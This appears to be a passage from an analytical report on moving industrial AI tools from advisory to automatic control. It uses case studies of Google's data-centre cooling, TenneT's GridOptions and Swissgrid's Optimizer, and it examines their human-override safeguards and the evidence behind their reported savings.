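| Advisory mode | 1 | AI helps people gather information, analyse it or decide |
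| Supervised automatic control | 2 | AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| Wider limits | 2, or 3 if people can rarely or never step in | AI operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

Shadow running is the loosest match because the levels describe how a system works with people, and a shadow run is only a test. Widening a tool's limits doesn't move it to Level 3 while someone still supervises it, but leaving the supervisor's desk unstaffed at night does, even if the limits stay the same.

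The levels measure how much people are involved, not how much harm a tool can do. A Level 2 tool that adjusts cooling water by one degree is less dangerous than a Level 1 tool that advises a hurried operator to disconnect a power line, so a company can't use the level alone to decide how much evidence it needs.

Guidance is most developed for the middle of the scale. EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024, and Level 3 appears only in the draft from June 2026. Binding rules will take longer. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period on the agency's general proposal closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation. None of this binds a grid company or a data centre, but engineers outside aviation have started to borrow the categories.

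### Google's data centres

Google's cooling system is the best-known example of a tool that moved from advice to automatic control. Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. Their best settings depend on the weather, the computing load and how the machines affect each other, so a rule that works at one site may not work at another.

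In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could discard settings that would break an operating limit. Staff at one live data centre then switched the system's recommendations on and off. Google reported that the site used 40% less energy for cooling with them on, which cut its overall PUE overhead by 15%.

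The 15% reduction applies only to overhead energy, which is a small share of the total. A hypothetical data centre with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 units of computing. Cutting the 12 by 15% saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of the building's energy. This is still a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size. The announcement also describes the 40% as a maximum in one place and as a consistent result in another, and it shows results from only one "typical day" of testing.

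The operators learned from the advice, for example, to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also found implementing the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could make similar savings without them having to implement every change.

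Google then gave the system direct control. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of many combinations of settings, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre. An operator carrying out these instructions by hand would have to do so 288 times a day.

Google added eight safeguards. Two work before the system acts:

- The system estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
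- It checks the chosen action against limits that the operators set, and the data centre's own control system then checks it again.

Two work while it is in control:

- The AI system, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant contact with the equipment.
- Software continuously monitors whether the system is breaking any safety limit.

The other four deal with problems:

- If the system breaks a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
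- The switch is gradual, so that the equipment doesn't suffer a sudden change.
- Ordinary rule-based control is always ready to take over.
- Operators can override the system at any time.

None of these requires anyone to understand the neural networks. Most limit what a bad decision can do or how long it can last.

Google also kept the automatic system within narrower limits than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The improvement over past performance, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The weather may also have contributed. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water.

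The 40% and 30% savings were measured differently, so they don't show that automation reduced the savings. The first figure comes from switching advice on and off at one site, and the second from comparing several sites with their own past. Without a similar group of data centres that kept the old controls, nobody can say how much of the 30% came from the AI system and how much from new equipment, the weather or what the operators had already learned. Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators used the override, which would be the best sign of whether they were content to leave the system in charge.

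### TenneT's GridOptions

The GridOptions tool at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has stayed in advisory mode. It looks for changes to substation connections that would prevent overloads the next day. Its first version covered nine substations in an area where cheap land has attracted many solar parks, creating power flow patterns that operators hadn't seen before.

As Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe it, the method has four main steps:

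1. The tool quickly estimates the power on every line for each permitted arrangement of the substations and each period of the day, both normally and after a failure.
2. It keeps the arrangements that avoid overloads for longest, because operators dislike frequent switching.
3. It combines these into plans for the whole day. Plans can differ in how heavily they load the lines, how often they require switching and how far they depart from the normal arrangement. The tool gives these aims many different random weights and finds the best plans for each set.
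4. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 varied ones, and recalculates them in the simulator that operators already use.

Operators see a table with a row for each measure of each plan and a column for each period of the day. Yellow marks the periods when a line would be close to its limit, and red marks those when it would be over. Operators can compare a plan that removes every overload but needs several switching actions with one that leaves a brief overload and needs only two. They can also open a plan to see the load on each line and the exact switches involved. In the first trials, fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and the tool's plans were better than the ones operators usually considered.

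Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this design to reduce both underuse and over-reliance, because operators weigh the evidence for and against several options instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. It may also give operators some of the control that made people more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model. Nobody has yet compared it with a version of GridOptions that shows only the best plan.

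TenneT found that computing new plans every day took too long and gave operators too much to absorb, since they have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The company therefore gave them a shortlist, which engineers and operators revise together about once a month. The shortlist can omit a plan that would have suited a particular day better, but operators see the same plans often enough to learn how each one performs.

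In 2025, all eight senior operators who used the tool took part in an evaluation. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, report these scores out of 100:

| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

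To measure task success, each operator was given 11 small tasks, such as finding the hours with overloads. Four did everything without help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. The score shows that operators could navigate the tool, but not whether it improved their decisions, because nobody did the same tasks without it.

The trust score came from a questionnaire that asked partly about AI tools in general. The operators had little experience with such tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but positive about its potential to support their work. They differed in how much they wanted to know about how the tool worked. Their trust was moderate, at 69, and that was enough for them to use the tool competently in a test.

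The workload and usability scores are much weaker evidence. Only three operators gave them, and the researchers had picked two of them for doing best on the tasks. A workload of zero is hard to believe for any real job in a control room. These operators also did a few tasks one at a time, without the pressure of a difficult shift. Even they rated the tool lower on how well it fitted in with their other systems.

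The evaluation's most serious gap is that the tool never gave poor advice, so nobody knows whether these operators would notice if it did. Viebahn and colleagues point this out, and say it is still unclear whether using the tool builds trust in people who start with little. They also don't report how often operators used GridOptions in their daily work or how much money it saved. Two of the five researchers worked for TenneT.

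*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a Delft University of Technology thesis (Koster, 2025), reports that GridOptions was still only advising operators in October 2025. Advice may be enough, because operators consult the tool the evening before, when they have time to compare plans, so automatic control would save them little effort. It would also require new equipment, because operators can't work some of the switches remotely.

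GridOptions is also a weak test of attitudes to machine learning. Researchers call it an AI tool, but its first version used optimisation and fast power-flow calculations, and machine learning was only an idea for speeding it up later. Operators could trace any plan to line loads calculated in their own simulator, which they can't do with a neural network.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, is the clearest example of a company whose operators did not use a useful advisory tool. Generation and consumption must match at every moment. When they don't, Swissgrid buys control energy, which means it pays power stations and other suppliers to produce more or less.

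The operators choose mainly between two kinds of control energy. Secondary control energy responds automatically and reaches full power within five minutes. Tertiary control energy takes longer to arrive but is usually cheaper. An operator who sees an imbalance coming can order tertiary energy in time and keep secondary energy for emergencies. To do that, the operator has to forecast the imbalance and compare current prices. *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid's description of the tool, says staff hardly have time for such analysis on a busy day.

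The Optimizer, which grew out of several master's theses, makes the forecast and works out which control energy to order. Swissgrid (2026) recounts that operators were sceptical when the prototype reached the control room. They had been doing this work for decades, and one objection was "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" Hardly anyone used the tool, partly because it took so much time.

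After frank discussions with the operators, Swissgrid brought a team of interns into the control centre to help run the tool, which increased its use. The teams later agreed at a joint meeting to try full automation. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* dates the tool's first use to May 2024 and its automatic operation to April 2025, so the advisory stage lasted about eleven months. The tool now orders control energy by itself up to a certain threshold, and operators regularly check the results.

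The interns helped Swissgrid out of the evidence trap, because the tool could build up a record without adding much to the operators' work. Their success suggests that the extra work was a large part of the problem. But the interns may also have been less sceptical than people with decades of experience, and the discussions were continuing at the same time, so it's unclear from this case how much of the problem was workload and how much was distrust. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* also credits the regular shift teams with expanding the tool's use. Swissgrid hasn't published the rate of use before or after the interns arrived.

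Once the tool was automatic, operators had to make an effort to stop it, rather than to follow it as they had in advisory mode. Reliance could therefore rise sharply even if nobody trusted the tool more than before.

### How much the Optimizer saved

In its results for 2025, Swissgrid (2026) says the tool saved around €20 million in control energy costs that year. The company spent about 177 million Swiss francs on control energy in 2025, so without the tool it would have spent roughly a tenth more. Swissgrid doesn't explain how it calculated the saving or what it compared the costs with. Its annual report mentions savings of "tens of millions of francs" without giving a period.

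Comparing costs with the previous year's would greatly exaggerate the tool's effect. Swissgrid's *Financial Report 2025* shows that the cost of energy for balancing and related services fell by 88.7 million francs. It attributes the fall in procurement costs mainly to lower market prices, better purchasing and the Optimizer, in that order. If the €20 million is also a saving relative to 2024, the tool accounts for about a fifth of the 88.7 million.

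Swissgrid activated 22% less secondary control energy in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but it attributes this only partly to the new tool (Swissgrid, 2026). Energy companies had also improved their solar forecasts, which reduced the imbalances that Swissgrid had to correct. A June 2026 presentation by the Swiss supplier Primeo Energie (2026) lists another cause, a price cap of €1,000 per megawatt-hour that the regulator introduced in March 2025. The Optimizer became automatic a month later, so a before-and-after comparison of costs would combine the effects of the cap and the automation.

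Swissgrid could measure the saving more reliably. It has records of the imbalances and the prices suppliers offered, so engineers could calculate what the old procedure would have cost on the same days, though they would still have to guess what operators would have done. Returning control to the operators on a few randomly chosen days each month would remove the need to guess, but Swissgrid would lose some savings on those days.

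### When advice is more work than automation

| | Google | TenneT | Swissgrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the tool is needed | Every five minutes | Once a day | Throughout the day |
| Latest reported stage | Automatic (2018) | Advisory (2025) | Automatic up to a threshold (2026) |
| Problem with the advice | Too much work to carry out | Too many new plans to absorb | Scepticism and extra work |
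| Reported benefit | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | 10–20% less load on congested lines | About €20 million in 2025 |
| Compared with | Past performance | Calculated loads without switching | Not stated |
| Who reports it | Google | TenneT and research partners | Swissgrid |

Advisory mode was an obstacle at Google and Swissgrid because operators had to act on each piece of advice. Both companies got more use out of their tools by removing that requirement. Google's operators asked for the change, and they had little reason to fear it because they kept the override and set the limits themselves.

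How often a tool gives advice seems to explain much of the difference. Suppose each recommendation takes two minutes to check and carry out (these numbers are invented). If one arrives every five minutes, handling them takes up 40% of a shift. A more complicated recommendation that needs twenty minutes but arrives once a day takes up about 4% of an eight-hour shift. In the first case, c in the decision rule may be larger than the benefit of any single recommendation, and people are right to ignore most of them. Automation reduces c to almost zero, even if the advice is no better.

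The two automatic tools also make decisions that are easy to correct, so neither has to be nearly perfect to be worth using. A bad cooling setting can be changed five minutes later. If the Optimizer orders too little tertiary energy, secondary control energy makes up the difference automatically, at a higher price. A bad switching plan on an overloaded grid could do much more harm before anyone corrected it, so TenneT has good reason to leave that decision with people.

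Low use is a reason to shorten the advisory stage and make a tool automatic only if shadow running and simulator tests have already shown that its advice is good, and if operators say they ignore it because using it takes too much work. ACAT, the experimental grid tool tested at a US government laboratory, was slow to use, which automation would have fixed. But it also kept recommending that operators cut off customers, so automating it would have caused blackouts.

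Instead of automating fully, a company in that position could let operators approve a whole day's plan at once, or have the tool carry out a proposal after one click. Swissgrid's use of interns was another alternative, and probably a cheap one.

### Pilots that stall and authority that companies withdraw

These three cases can't show how often staged deployment works. None had a control group, and Google and Swissgrid reported their own successes. Companies have much less reason to publicize a pilot they ended or a tool whose authority they withdrew, so the published record probably makes the method look better than it is.

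Google's example also doesn't seem to have persuaded most of the industry. Eight years after Gamble and Gao's account, only 31% of the data-centre owners and operators in the Uptime Institute's survey would let an adequately trained AI system control equipment such as cooling. Many of them run buildings for customers who would leave if a server room overheated once, and few can call DeepMind's engineers when something goes wrong. Their caution may be reasonable even if Google's results are accurate.

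Flint is a different kind of counterexample. The city stopped using its lead-pipe model even though the model had not failed. The people who had learned to work with it had left, and their successors did not have to give a reason for dropping it.

A pilot can also go on for years without anyone deciding to end it. Each month of shadow running costs money and brings no savings, and each month of advisory mode takes up operators' time. A company can prevent this by writing down at the start who will decide, when, on what evidence, and what happens if that person does nothing. It can also list the failures that would take authority away from the tool, and require anyone who wants to drop it for another reason to explain why. Flint's contractor would then have had to look at the model's results, though it could still have chosen not to trust the model.
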